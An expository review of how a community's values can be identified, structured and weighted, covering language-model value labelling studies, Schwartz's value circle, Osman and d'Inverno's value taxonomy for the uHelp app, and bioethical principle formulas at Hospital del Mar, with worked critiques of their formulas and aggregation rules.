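Six reviewers checked the labels on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They judged the model's output right in 98.8 per cent of cases for the assistant's values and 93.8 per cent for the users'. Reviewers thought about which values they would have named, then decided whether the model's answer covered them and its reasoning made sense. This partly explains the high figures, because it is easier to accept a reasonable answer than to arrive at the same one independently. Huang and colleagues also did not measure whether the reviewers agreed with one another. Claude was labelling its own conversations, so the labels may have been biased towards helpfulness, which its training emphasises.

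The same procedure could run on a group's messages instead of an assistant's. A community like uHelp could have a model read a year of requests and replies and produce a draft list of values overnight, whereas Axies would take three people an afternoon. But the draft would reflect the model's own tendencies. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) cites a warning from research on machine moral judgment that lists built from data can reproduce cultural and social biases in the model's training data, and so need separate checks.

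### How well do models detect values compared with people?

Such checks usually compare a model's labels with those of human readers, which assumes that human readers agree. Often they don't.

Chetvergov and colleagues gave 20 language models 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values. For each text, the models named the value it expressed most clearly and two runners-up. Their first choice was right 68.3 per cent of the time, and the right value was among the three 89.2 per cent of the time. When two people independently labelled the same text, they chose the same value only 62.4 per cent of the time.

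Individual people matched the reference values 78.1 per cent of the time, which is better than the average model but worse than the best one, Gemma-4-26B, at 85.9 per cent. These figures don't show that the models did better than people, because two other language models had picked the reference values, and the researchers kept only texts on which those two agreed. This removed most of the texts that confuse models.

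The pattern of mistakes matters more for anyone studying a group. In about half of the errors, the models chose a closely related value, twice as often as their general labelling habits would predict. Some errors also went mainly in one direction. The models read 29.5 per cent of the universalism texts as benevolence but made the opposite mistake only 2.9 per cent of the time. Random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of messages, but errors in one direction add up, so the analysis could mistake a charity that cares about strangers everywhere for a group that cares mainly about its own members.

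Ordinary social media posts produced much less agreement. Epstein and colleagues gave 1,079 Americans training and a short test, then asked them to rate how strongly posts from X expressed each of the 19 values in Schwartz's later list. The average correlation between two people's rankings of the values in a post was 0.201, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The average between a person's ranking and that of GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, was 0.165. This rose to 0.294, above the average between two people, after the researchers trained the model on 600 posts about which people largely agreed. It reached 0.334 when they also used each person's answers to 25 extra questions to predict how that person would read a post.

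This measure is harsh. If two people each see only one value in a post, and those values differ, their correlation is slightly below zero, even though they agree that the other 17 are absent. But some of the disagreement looks real. Everyone thought that a post pointing out that not all disabilities are visible expressed concern for others, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility. For eight of the 19 values, people who held the value themselves were more likely to see it in a post. A newcomer reading her colleagues' messages may likewise see her own values in them.

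Language models did best in a study of moral foundations by Skorski and Landowska, which compared three models with nearly 700 annotators on more than 100,000 tweets, Reddit comments and news passages. The models typically ranked among the top quarter of annotators. They missed 19.4 per cent of the moral content, against 52.7 per cent for people, but raised false alarms in 16.1 per cent of cases, against 10.1 per cent for people.

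No answer key existed, so the researchers estimated the correct answers statistically from the annotators' agreements and disagreements, and whether people "missed" something depends on that estimate. An independent expert reviewed posts where a model had detected far more moral content than people had, and agreed with the model's labels in most cases. Yet one model labelled an angry comment about a therapist who had betrayed a confidence with all five moral foundations, including sanctity. Some readers will consider that sensitive, and others excessive. For a first draft of a group's list of values, over-detection is the lesser fault, because members can strike out a value that doesn't belong more easily than they can notice one that is missing.

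Other tests favour people, or at least experienced ones. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A judge built from two GPT-4.1 models scored about 0.62 with human annotators, while two humans scored 0.75 with each other on which values were present and 0.81 on whether the text endorsed them. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025) had five people and several models decide whether texts used moral language to press a demand. The models agreed with one another about as much as the people did, but the experts on the project agreed most. In *Value Imprint* (2024), five annotators reached 0.85 on a similar scale after long discussions of what each category covered. People seem able to learn to apply a list of values consistently, though this may only show that they have learned each other's conventions.

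Single sentences from political news and manifestos are even harder. About half express no value, and the rest often only hint at one. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, scored programs on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed values and false alarms, and counts rare values as much as common ones. Their best specially trained program scored 0.314 and the best general language model 0.241. Giving the language models the whole article instead of one sentence often made them worse. Short definitions of the relevant values helped a little.

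Yeste and Rosso used models from 2024 and early 2025 and gave them no worked examples, so today's best models would probably score higher. But better models won't remove the disagreement among readers. If ten members of a group read the same message in three ways, there may be no single right label for a model to find. Yeste and Rosso advise against using such models to profile individuals. They think the results suit the study of many texts together, which fits the task of listing a group's values fairly well.

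### What text leaves out

Even a perfect reader could find only the values that someone had put into words. Giving a reason was optional in the Dutch consultations, so the collection contains no reasons from citizens who chose policies and wrote nothing. A parent who thinks uHelp's members treat her unfairly may simply stop using it, and the remaining messages will then come from people who are content. Privacy rules can also exclude some values. Huang and colleagues dropped any label that appeared in only one or a few conversations. This loses little in a sample of 300,000, but in a team of twelve it could remove every value that only the two night-shift nurses hold.

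Values that everyone shares may also go unmentioned, so the most deeply rooted ones, which belong to Schein's basic assumptions, could be the hardest to find in a group's messages. Disputes are probably the best place to look. Claude stated its values openly more often when it resisted or redirected a request than when it simply helped, and people probably do the same. A newcomer might learn more from one long argument about a late cancellation than from a hundred friendly exchanges. Liscio and colleagues suggest that programs could also uncover unstated values by asking people why they made a particular choice instead of what they value in general.

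People also voice values for effect. A program that reads the help desk's internal chat can't easily distinguish a sincere remark about honesty from one that an employee wrote for his manager, and this gets harder once employees know that a program is reading. The author of a text may not hold the values it expresses. For example, when a user asked Claude for a prayer, the reviewers of *Values in the Wild* could not settle whether "religious devotion" counted as one of Claude's values.

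Writing tools can also change the values that a group's messages express. Epstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which language models rewrote constructive comments from hostile threads about gay people and Muslims. Readers saw more benevolence and universalism in the rewritten comments, and less of values such as tradition and conformity. If members of a group polish their messages with the same assistant, the values they appear to share may come partly from the assistant. An analyst could check by comparing the messages with the members' unedited speech in meetings.

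## How do a group's values relate to one another and to checkable facts?

Two kinds of connection between a group's values are easy to mix up. One value can be a more specific form of another, as reciprocity is of fairness. Values can also support or conflict with one another. For example, fairness conflicted with the care of a child when the uHelp member had used up his requests and needed someone to collect his daughter. A description of the group should cover both kinds of connection and tie each value to facts that a person or program can check.

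### Which values support each other and which conflict

Schwartz's circle is the best-known account of how values support and oppose each other. It runs from universalism through benevolence, conformity and tradition (which share a segment), security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction, then back to universalism. Neighbouring values have similar motives, so one action can often serve both. A promotion, for instance, may bring both success and status. Values on opposite sides of the circle are hard to pursue together.

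Schwartz groups the values into two oppositions. Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) is opposite conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence) is opposite self-enhancement (power and achievement). Hedonism belongs partly to openness to change and partly to self-enhancement. i2Insights' *Understanding values* (2022), a summary of the theory, lists power against universalism and tradition against hedonism among the conflicts that people experience almost everywhere.

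The theory also explains why these values are opposites. Values differ in whether they mainly concern oneself or one's relations with other people, and in whether they protect against threats or express growth. Power and universalism differ in both respects, because power is about oneself and protects against threats, whereas universalism is about other people and expresses growth.

The evidence comes mostly from questionnaires in which people rate how important items such as "equality" and "pleasure" are as guiding principles in their lives. Researchers calculate how strongly the ratings of each pair of items correlate, then use multidimensional scaling to draw a map on which items with similar patterns of ratings lie close together. If the theory is right, the values should appear on this map in the predicted order around a centre. Schwartz reports in *Toward refining the theory of basic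 human values* that the items for each value typically form a separate region of the map. In *Refining the theory of basic individual values* (2012), he and many co-authors tested the longer list of 19 values on 6,059 people in 15 samples from ten countries, and found that the maps "largely" supported the predicted order.

These maps show which values tend to matter to the same people. They don't show that serving one value harms its opposite. For example, a politician can use her power to protect a forest. The maps also describe individuals, whereas a group can include people with opposing values, such as a help desk whose manager cares about power and whose staff care about benevolence. A newcomer could still use the circle to guess which of a group's values are likely to clash, if those values are on it.

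Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues (2019), in *On Conforming and Conflicting Values*, define conflict in terms of particular actions instead. They give each value $v$ a "value state", a number that rises when an action promotes the value and falls when an action goes against it. For an action $a$ in a state of the world $s$, they write

$$(s,a,v)\to v^{\uparrow},\quad (s,a,v)\to v^{\downarrow}\quad\text{or}\quad (s,a,v)\to v^{\leftrightarrow}$$

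depending on whether the number rises, falls or stays the same. Two values conflict with respect to $a$ and $s$ if the action raises one and lowers the other, and they conform if the action moves both in the same direction.

Suppose a buyer values both frugality and quality. A flimsy plastic table costs $100 and a sturdy wooden one $200. Buying the plastic table promotes frugality but goes against quality, so the two values conflict. If the shop halves the price of the wooden table, buying it promotes both, though the buyer's values haven't changed.

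Chhogyal and colleagues call two values inherently conflicting if every action, in every state, either moves them in opposite directions or leaves both unchanged. Their example is a free market economy and a regulated one, since a law that raises tariffs promotes regulation and goes against the free market. Because the definition covers every action, one can discuss such conflicts without mentioning a particular one. A set of values is inconsistent if it contains both values in such a pair, and two groups' values conflict if one group holds a value and the other holds its inherent opposite. They also prove that two values that inherently conflict with the same third value always rise and fall together. They propose treating those two as a single value, so that no value has more than one inherent opposite.

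Two values conflict inherently only if they conflict in every situation, so few pairs are likely to qualify. The researchers offer pro-choice and pro-life as a natural pair, but free contraception could arguably both reduce the number of abortions and give women more control over whether to have children. Most conflicts that a newcomer meets will depend on the situation. At the electricity company's help desk, a quick answer to a simple question is also kind, and speed and kindness conflict only when a caller is confused or upset. Learning which situations make the two conflict would help the newcomer more than recording them as opposites.

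*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) uses medical cases that each offer two choices. Tags show whether each choice promotes, violates or does not affect each of the four principles of medical ethics. Each case must involve at least two principles, and there must be some tension between its choices. A case can meet the tension requirement if each choice promotes a different principle, or if one choice promotes a principle that the other violates. The second kind of case isn't always a dilemma, because the choice that promotes the principle might also be better on every other principle.

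### The value taxonomy

To record which values are more specific forms of others, Osman and d’Inverno use a graph that they call a value taxonomy. They define it as

$$\mathcal{V}=(N,E,I),\qquad N=N_l\cup N_\phi$$

where $N$ is a set of nodes, $E$ a set of edges between them and $I$ a function that gives nodes their importance. There are two kinds of node. Label nodes, in $N_l$, are names of values such as "fairness" or "reciprocity". Property nodes, in $N_\phi$, are conditions that a computer can check, such as whether a member has offered help more often than she has asked for it. Each edge $(n_p,n_c)$ runs from a parent to a child and means that the parent is the more general idea. $I$ may leave a node's importance undefined, in which case a program can sometimes work it out from the nodes around it.

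The graph is directed, meaning each edge runs one way, and acyclic, meaning that following the edges never leads back to the starting point. If the graph had a cycle, a value could be a more specific form of itself.

A node in this structure may have several parents, whereas a node in an ordinary tree has at most one. Osman and d'Inverno give the example of equal treatment, which is a more specific form of both social justice and equality. In a tree, they would have to choose one parent or enter equal treatment twice, and someone who later revised one copy might forget the other.

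Property nodes can appear only at the ends of the graph, with no edges starting from them. In their longer paper, Osman and d'Inverno give three reasons for this rule. First, it would be odd for a concrete condition to be more general than an abstract value. Second, one condition could sensibly be the parent of another, but a program would then need a way to check that the child is a special case of the parent. For example, a member who asks for no more help than she offers each month also meets that limit over the year, so the monthly condition is a special case of the yearly one. Third, if properties could appear anywhere, someone would have to decide whether those near the top should count for more than those near the bottom when scoring behaviour. Osman and d'Inverno leave open the possibility of relaxing the rule later.

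None of the edges represents conflict between values. Fairness and the care of a child would each have their own taxonomy, and neither taxonomy would show that the two can clash. A value's importance can be negative, but this means that the person or group opposes the value, not that the value conflicts with another.

Property nodes may represent conflicts between values better than a second kind of edge, which would have to specify the situations in which each conflict arises. If two values both have checkable properties, a program can test whether an action would bring the world closer to satisfying one and further from satisfying the other. This test applies Chhogyal and colleagues' definition of conflict to conditions that a computer can measure.

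### What fairness means at uHelp

When Osman and d'Inverno discussed uHelp with the single parents, fairness meant a balance between giving and taking. They later considered the app for a community whose volunteers support older people. The older people are free to volunteer too, but they mostly just ask for help with daily tasks. A rule that members must give as much as they take would stop the app from helping the people it was meant for. In this community, fairness meant dividing the work evenly among the volunteers.

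Both meanings fit into one taxonomy:

- Fairness
  - Reciprocity
    - Balanced give and take
      - $p_1$: a member's requests are in proportion to her offers of help
      - $p_2$: a member's requests are in proportion to the number of times others chose her to help
  - Fair treatment
    - Balanced division of labour
      - $p_3$: volunteers receive roughly equal numbers of tasks
    - Fitting reward (no property yet)

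The researchers themselves added the value "fitting reward" to make the example richer. It reflects the idea that some tasks are more demanding than others, and it shows that a value can stay abstract until someone finds a way to check it.

They also imagine how balanced give and take might have acquired two properties. Suppose the app started with $p_2$. Some members volunteer repeatedly, but nobody picks them, so the app stops them from asking for help. The community then adds $p_1$, which gives them credit for offering.

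Even within this one taxonomy, $p_2$ and $p_3$ can conflict although both count as fairness, and the graph does not show this. Under $p_2$, a mother who has asked for a lot of help needs others to choose her often as a volunteer before she is back in balance. Under $p_3$, the next task should go to whichever volunteer has had the fewest tasks, who may be someone else.

### Different contexts and changing values

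Each community can have its own version of the general taxonomy. Osman and d'Inverno call this a context-based taxonomy and write it as $\mathcal{V}_c=(N,E,I_c)$, where $c$ is the context. It has the same nodes and edges as the general one and differs only in the importance of the nodes. In their example, the volunteers who help older people give $p_1$ and $p_2$ an importance of 0 and $p_3$ an importance of 0.9. A program can then hide every branch that leads only to properties with zero importance, which leaves the path from fairness to $p_3$.

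The single parents might also learn from the other community. The researchers imagine them looking at the enlarged taxonomy, deciding that an even division of labour matters to them too, and setting $p_1$ to 0.8, $p_2$ to 0 and $p_3$ to 0.7. Such learning is a good reason to keep the whole graph, even though a program that only scores behaviour needs just the properties. People can read the labels, see what other groups have meant by the same word and discuss whether to adopt that meaning.

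If a community needs a value that the general taxonomy lacks, someone has to add it there first. The model is less flexible about links between values, because a group cannot switch off just one of a value's links. Suppose a group thinks equal treatment matters as a form of equality but is unrelated to social justice. Setting the importance of equal treatment to zero would remove it from under both equality and social justice.

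The taxonomy also has to change when a group's values change. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel, in *Design for value change* (2018), distinguishes five kinds of change. For each kind, the table gives a real or invented example from uHelp and the part of the taxonomy it would affect.

| Kind of change | Example | What changes in the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| A new value emerges | Members come to value freedom from constant notifications | A new top node |
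| An existing value becomes relevant | Privacy starts to matter because the app shows members' locations | An importance that was zero |
| Priorities shift | Members come to rank the care of children above fairness | The importance of existing nodes |
| People understand a value differently | Fairness comes to include an even division of labour | Label nodes below the value |
| People apply a value differently | The app counts offers of help as well as help given | Property nodes |

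A survey that collects only the names and rankings of values would miss the last two kinds. The uHelp members could rank fairness first every year while changing their minds about what it requires. A newcomer who relied on last year's description would know that fairness comes first but might still offend people.

Some of a group's values come to light only in conversation. Hospital del Mar gave Osman and d'Inverno the four standard principles of medical ethics as its values, but three more emerged from their discussions with the doctors: cost efficiency, pain control and quality of life. It is hard to tell whether these three were new or had just gone unmentioned, but whoever draws the taxonomy has to add them either way.

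### A formula that points the wrong way

The rule that says how far an action or a state of the world promotes a value is called its grounding. In a value taxonomy the property nodes supply it. Osman and d’Inverno leave the choice of language for writing properties open. A property can describe an outcome, but it can also apply to an action itself, such as a ban on lying whatever the result. They write the three uHelp properties as

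$$p_1:\ \frac{\text{requests}}{\text{offers}}>1\qquad p_2:\ \frac{\text{requests}}{\text{times chosen}}>1\qquad p_3:\ \text{difference}(D,U)<\varepsilon$$

In $p_3$, $D$ is the share of tasks that each volunteer received, $U$ is an equal share for everyone, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference that still counts as fair. One measure of difference that they suggest is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

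$$\sum_i D_i\ln\frac{D_i}{U_i}$$

which is zero when everyone has the same share. If three volunteers did five, four and three of twelve tasks, it comes to about 0.02. If they did ten, one and one, it comes to about 0.53. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, the first division would count as balanced and the second would not.

The formula for $p_1$ appears to be the wrong way round. A member who has made eight requests and four offers of help has a ratio of two, which is greater than one, so she satisfies $p_1$. But the same paper explains fairness in this community as not asking for more help than one volunteers, and she has asked for twice as much. A member with four requests and eight offers has a ratio of 0.5 and fails, although he is the sort of member the parents wanted. The example of a property in the taxonomy's definition, offering help more often than asking for it, is also the opposite of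 $p_1$. The formula for $p_2$ has the same fault.

This is not a misprint in one draft. The same inequality is in the paper that Osman and d’Inverno published in the proceedings of a 2024 conference on multi-agent systems, and in their longer paper. It also carries over into the formula for how well behaviour satisfies $p_1$. With $R$ for the ratio of requests to offers, that formula is

$$sd=\begin{cases}\dfrac{R-1}{R_{\max}-1} & \text{if } R>1\\[2ex] R-1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

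where $R_{\max}$ is the highest ratio considered possible. If $R_{\max}$ is 5, the member with eight requests and four offers scores 0.25, and the one with four requests and eight offers scores −0.5. Someone who has offered help ten times and never asked for any scores −1, the lowest possible result.

The problem doesn't show in the worked example because the researchers chose its scores instead of calculating them. They imagine a community whose incentives to volunteer produce a score of 0.5 on $p_1$, and whose norms for spreading tasks produce 0.9 on $p_3$. They weight these scores by importances of 1 and 0.5, then average them to get an overall alignment with fairness of 0.475. But by their formula, again with $R_{\max}$ at 5, a score of 0.5 means that members make three requests for every offer. If the incentives worked and more people volunteered, the score would fall.

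The mistake barely affects the model, since the properties are only illustrations and reversing the inequality would correct them. Writing $p_1$ as requests ≤ offers would also avoid dividing by zero when a newcomer has not yet offered anything. The same researchers give a version elsewhere with a limit of 125 per cent, and its inequality is the right way round.

An app that enforced the printed formula would turn away generous members and let greedy ones ask as often as they liked. The parents might not have noticed this in advance, because Osman and d'Inverno expect stakeholders to agree on the labels and engineers to write the properties, so everyone could approve of "balanced give and take" without seeing the code. The simplest safeguard is to describe a few members to the community, ask which of them are behaving fairly, and compare the answers with the formula's results.

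### Several formulas for one value

A formula can also fit its label well and still be only one of several reasonable choices. Osman gives the example of income inequality, which economists measure with the Gini index, the Palma ratio, the Theil index and many others. The Gini index is the average difference between two people's incomes, divided by twice the mean income. The Palma ratio is the income of the richest 10 per cent divided by that of the poorest 40 per cent. The Theil index averages $(x/\mu)\ln(x/\mu)$ over everyone, where $x$ is a person's income and $\mu$ the mean.

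These measures can give different answers about which of two groups is more equal. Suppose the electricity company gives each of two ten-person teams a bonus of 1,000 euros to divide among its members.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| How they divide it | Six people get 60, one gets 100, three get 180 | Four people get 60, five get 110, one gets 210 |
| Gini index | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Theil index | 0.13 | 0.09 |
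| Palma ratio | 0.75 | 0.88 |

Higher numbers mean more inequality on all three measures. Team A is less equal than team B by the Gini and Theil indices, but more equal by the Palma ratio. The Palma ratio leaves out the five people between the poorest four and the richest one. In team B those five do fairly well, which lowers the Gini and Theil indices but doesn't affect the Palma ratio. A company that wanted to promote equality could therefore reward either team, depending on which measure it used.

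None of these formulas is wrong in the way $p_1$ is. The choice between them depends on whether people object mainly to the gap between the top and the bottom or to differences at every level. Economists can't settle that for a particular group, but the staff could if someone showed them both teams and asked which had been fairer.

Even a threshold involves a choice of this kind. Osman and d’Inverno also suggest the earth mover's distance as a measure for $p_3$. It reflects how much one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If moving a task between any two volunteers counts as one step, making the division into five, four and three tasks equal requires moving one task out of twelve, a distance of about 0.08. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.05, the division would fail on this measure but pass on the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

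Medical justice is harder still, because its competing meanings differ in more than how they are calculated. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) distinguishes justice as need, as equity and as equality, which means distributing resources equally. When the 11 language models in the study chose justice over other principles, they most often chose equality. A hospital that understands justice as treating the sickest patients first and a model of this kind could both rank justice highest, yet the model would recommend giving everyone the same.

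### Learning what doctors mean from cases

Researchers have tried to find out what the four bioethical principles mean to the people who apply them at Hospital del Mar. They began with several months of discussions with three doctors. *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, 2024) describes these discussions as productive but slow, and they covered only those doctors' views. The team therefore designed a study in which staff judge concrete cases and a program looks for formulas that match their judgments.

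The team adopted a division of the principles into two kinds from the medical ethicist Robert Veatch, and each kind needs a different sort of formula. Beneficence (doing good) and non-maleficence (avoiding harm) concern what happens to the patient, so one can assess them by comparing the patient's condition before and after treatment. If $c_i$ is the patient's score on one criterion before treatment and $c'_i$ the score afterwards, the general form is

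$$f_V=G_V\left(\sum_i g^i_V(c_i,c'_i)\right)$$

where the functions $g^i_V$ and $G_V$ are what the study has to find. The simplest option is to add up the differences $c_i-c'_i$. Suppose a treatment reduces a patient's discomfort from 3 to 1 but raises her frailty from 1 to 2. The differences are +2 and −1, so the total is +1, and the treatment promotes the value slightly.

With the doctors' help, the researchers chose 13 criteria that apply to patients with any illness, including expected survival, frailty, social support and emotional distress. One is the Barthel index, which measures how well someone manages everyday activities such as eating and washing. A higher score is better, so simple subtraction would count a patient's recovery as harm unless someone reversed the scale first. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues say the ranges have to be designed to account for this. With 13 criteria,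 someone could easily overlook one and repeat the mistake in $p_1$.

Autonomy and justice depend on whether an action is acceptable in itself. The doctors named three norms for autonomy. Staff must tell the patient the consequences of having or refusing a treatment, unless she would rather not know. They must respect her wishes, and nobody may pressure her. The simplest formula scores each norm 1 if staff followed it and 0 if they broke it, multiplies each score by the norm's weight, and adds the results.

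The study's variables don't quite match these norms. They record whether the patient understood the instructions, whether staff informed her about each treatment and whether she decided without pressure, but not whether the staff then did what she wanted. A formula built from these three variables could give full marks for autonomy to a doctor who explained everything, let the patient decide freely and operated after she refused. The criteria for the patient's condition include whether she has left instructions about her care, but not whether anyone followed them. The search for an autonomy formula uses only the three variables above.

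The team does not yet have a formula for justice. Judging whether a hospital has treated one patient justly requires knowing how it treated similar patients, and the team could not find suitable variables for this. They hoped the open answers in the study would suggest some norms.

The study starts from 75 real patients. Five professionals each review 15 of them and pick out cases where a treatment might promote one principle and go against another. The researchers then vary the details of these cases to create about 150 artificial ones. Ten doctors and nurses take part in the main study, which has two phases:

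1. Each participant sees 15 cases, including the diagnosis, and predicts how a given treatment would change the patient's condition.
2. Each participant sees 45 other cases, with the predicted changes but no diagnosis, and marks every principle as promoted, demoted or not affected, or answers "don't know". Each case gets three judgments.

Asking about cases makes sense because most doctors would find it easier to say whether an operation respected a patient's autonomy than to write an equation for it. The researchers and the doctors suspect that the diagnosis doesn't affect whether a treatment promotes a value, but participants don't see the diagnosis in the second phase, so their answers can't show whether this is true.

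The program then searches through formulas built from the variables, whole numbers and the four operations of arithmetic. It starts with simple candidates, varies them, and looks for the formula $f$ with the highest score on

$$\mathit{Aff}(f)-\lambda\cdot \mathit{Comp}(f)$$

where $\mathit{Aff}$ measures how well the formula matches the participants' answers, $\mathit{Comp}$ counts its arithmetical operations, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for complexity. The penalty should produce formulas that doctors can read and argue with. As written, though, the rules also let a formula use the participant's own answer as one of its variables. The best formula would then simply be that answer, which matches perfectly and needs no arithmetic, so the researchers would have to exclude it.

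Even then, several formulas may fit about equally well, because there are 13 criteria before treatment and 13 afterwards but only 150 cases to narrow down the possible combinations. The formulas could give the same results on those cases but different results for the next patient. Testing them on new cases, and asking the staff about the cases where the results differ, would help to choose between them.

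The follow-up by Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues (2025), *Towards Automating the Design of Value-Aligned Clinical Protocols*, describes how to use such judgments. A program learns from labelled cases how far each treatment is likely to promote or demote each principle, on a scale from −1 to 1. It then discards any treatment if another is at least as good on every principle and better on at least one. If an operation scores 0.8 for beneficence and −0.4 for non-maleficence, a drug scores 0.3 and 0.1, and waiting scores 0.2 and 0, the program drops waiting because the drug is better on both. The doctor picks one of the remaining treatments, which are called Pareto-optimal. The paper gives no fitted formulas or test results, and leaves the analysis of the hospital's own protocols to future work.

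Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues conclude that a protocol made up of such treatments will, by construction, be aligned with all the principles. This doesn't follow, because a treatment stays on the list if it is the best on one principle, however badly it does on the others. An operation the patient has refused could stay on the list because it would do her the most good. Choosing between it and a treatment she accepts requires a view of how much autonomy matters compared with beneficence.

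The quality of the formulas also depends on how well the staff's answers reflect settled views. According to a project summary on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research results, medical professionals are not used to reasoning about values in everyday decisions. Some staff may be working out what they mean by autonomy as they go through the cases, and might answer the first few differently a week later. Repeating some cases would show how stable their answers are.

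The researchers ultimately want staff to use the results at work. VALAWAI's *Medical Protocols*, a plan from the European project behind the study, describes a tool that would connect to the hospital's existing system for deciding with patients how intensively to treat them. The tool would show professionals which values are promoted or demoted by an action they are considering. If it measured autonomy by the three variables in the study, it could indicate that a doctor was respecting a patient's autonomy when he was about to override her refusal.

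## How is the relative importance of values worked out?

A doctor who knows what beneficence and autonomy require still has to decide which matters more when a patient refuses the operation that would help her most. A group can prepare for such conflicts by ranking its values or giving each one a numerical weight. Someone identifying the group's values can ask members for the ranking or weights, or infer them from the members' choices and the reasons they give.

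### Rankings, partial rankings and weights

In a full ranking, for any two values, either one ranks higher or they tie. The three doctors at Hospital del Mar gave a full ranking: justice, non-maleficence, autonomy, beneficence. A partial ranking leaves some pairs uncompared. The doctors would have given a partial ranking if they had declined to compare autonomy with beneficence, which is different from judging them equally important.

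A ranking doesn't show how much more one value matters than another. Suppose one action promotes only justice, while another promotes non-maleficence and autonomy. Weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 fit the doctors' order and favour the second action by 1.25 to 1. Weights of 1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 also fit the order, but favour the first action by 1 to 0.7. Translating partial orders into numbers is easy, as Osman and d'Inverno say, but it adds information the doctors never gave.

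In Schwartz's original survey, respondents directly rate each item from −1 to 7, where 7 means supreme importance, 0 means none and −1 means that the respondent opposes the value. For uHelp, Osman and d'Inverno use a scale from −1 to 1, so that a group can oppose a value mildly or strongly. People use such scales differently, so someone who rates most items around 6 may have the same priorities as someone who rates most around 3. This is one reason to follow Schwartz's advice and use the order of the ratings.

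Requiring a full ranking of values can produce preferences that the respondents don't hold. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 language models to compare 16 values in pairs and to choose between two actions in 3,000 moral dilemmas. When the models could also answer that two values were equal or that it depended, each did so in at least 48 per cent of the comparisons between values, and some did so every time. A model's stated ranking predicted its choices better when these answers were left out. For one model, LLaMA-3.1-405B, the correlation between its stated ranking and the ranking implied by its choices rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7.

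But when the models could decline to choose in the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because they made too few definite choices to rank the values. People may behave differently, and a designer consulting uHelp's members could still offer "equal" and "it depends" as answers, and accept a partial ranking if that is all the members have.

### From properties up to fairness

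Few people will give a number to every node of a value taxonomy, the graph that runs from general values down to checkable properties. Osman and d'Inverno therefore calculate the missing numbers from the ones people do give. They require importance to be coherent, which means that a parent's importance has to be an aggregate of its children's. If every form of fairness matters little to a group, fairness itself can't matter greatly to it. With $X_n$ for the children of node $n$ and $A$ for the aggregation rule, they write

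$$I(n)=\mathop{A}_{n'\in X_n} I(n')$$

and ask $A$ to have three properties:

- Symmetry: the order of the children makes no difference, so $A(0.8,0)=A(0,0.8)$.
- Idempotence: if all the children have the same importance, so does the parent, or $A(i,\dots,i)=i$.
- Monotonicity: raising a child's importance never lowers the parent's.

Monotonicity and idempotence together keep the parent's importance between those of its least and most important children. Suppose the lowest importance among the children is 0.2. Lowering all the others to 0.2 can't raise the result, by monotonicity, and makes it exactly 0.2, by idempotence. The original result was therefore at least 0.2, and the same argument in reverse shows that it was no higher than the highest importance among the children. A rule that stays within these limits and is also symmetric and monotonic is an averaging operator. The mean, the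 median and the maximum are all examples. Osman and d'Inverno choose the mean because it is simple.

Their algorithm starts at the top of the taxonomy, works through the nodes and repeats until it finds no new numbers. What it does at a node depends on which numbers are available:

1. If the node and all its children have numbers, it checks that the node's number is the mean of its children's. If not, it reports an error and stops.
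2. If the node has a number and one child lacks one, it gives that child whatever number makes the mean come out right.
3. If the node has a number and several children lack one, it divides the remainder equally among them, unless one of them has a descendant with a number. In that case it waits.
4. If the node has no number but all its children do, it takes their mean.
5. If the node has no number and only some children do, it takes the mean of those and gives the result to the node and to the remaining children. Again, it waits if one of the remaining children has a descendant with a number.

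The single parents in the uHelp example set $p_1$ (requests in proportion to offers of help) to 0.8, $p_2$ (requests in proportion to times chosen) to 0 and $p_3$ (an even spread of tasks) to 0.7. Balanced give and take is directly above $p_1$ and $p_2$, so it gets their average, (0.8 + 0) / 2 = 0.4, and reciprocity, the value above it, also gets 0.4. Balanced division of labour has only $p_3$ below it, so it gets 0.7. Fair treatment also gets 0.7, by the fifth rule, because the other value below it, fitting reward, has no number. Fairness then gets the average of reciprocity and fair treatment, (0.4 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.55.

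The fifth rule also gives fitting reward an importance of 0.7, although nobody has said that it matters. If the parents later decided that rewards were irrelevant and set this to 0, fair treatment would fall to 0.35 and fairness to 0.375. The second rule can produce a value above the top of the scale. If a group rates fairness at 0.9 and reciprocity at 0.1, fair treatment has to be 1.7 for the mean of reciprocity and fair treatment to equal 0.9, and the published steps include no check for this.

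### The effect of dividing a value more finely

Suppose another community adds a third property under balanced give and take, such as a limit on requests at weekends. The single parents consider it irrelevant and set it to 0. Balanced give and take then falls from 0.4 to 0.8 / 3, or about 0.27, and fairness falls from 0.55 to about 0.48, even though what the parents care about hasn't changed.

This could change a decision. If the parents rate the care of children at 0.5, fairness outranks it before the addition but not after it. A member who has used up his requests and needs someone to collect his daughter would get a different answer because of a rule meant for other people. Osman and d'Inverno point out that Schwartz also averages ratings of specific values to score a general one. But Schwartz's list of items is the same for everyone, whereas Osman and d'Inverno expect communities to keep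 adding nodes to a shared taxonomy.

The simplest fix is to remove properties with zero importance before taking the mean. Osman and d'Inverno already hide these branches when they display a taxonomy. Fairness would then be (0.8 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.75, no matter how many irrelevant properties other communities added. But this rule breaks monotonicity. If the parents raised the importance of $p_2$ from 0 to 0.02, balanced give and take would drop from 0.8 to 0.41.

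Taking the maximum instead of the mean satisfies all three requirements, and an irrelevant property makes no difference unless the group opposes all the others. But the maximum depends only on the child with the highest importance. A community that gives $p_1$ an importance of 0.8 and cares about nothing else would value fairness as much as one that also cares strongly about $p_3$. Adding up the children's importances would distinguish these two communities, and zeros would not change the result, but the sum is not idempotent and can exceed the top of the scale.

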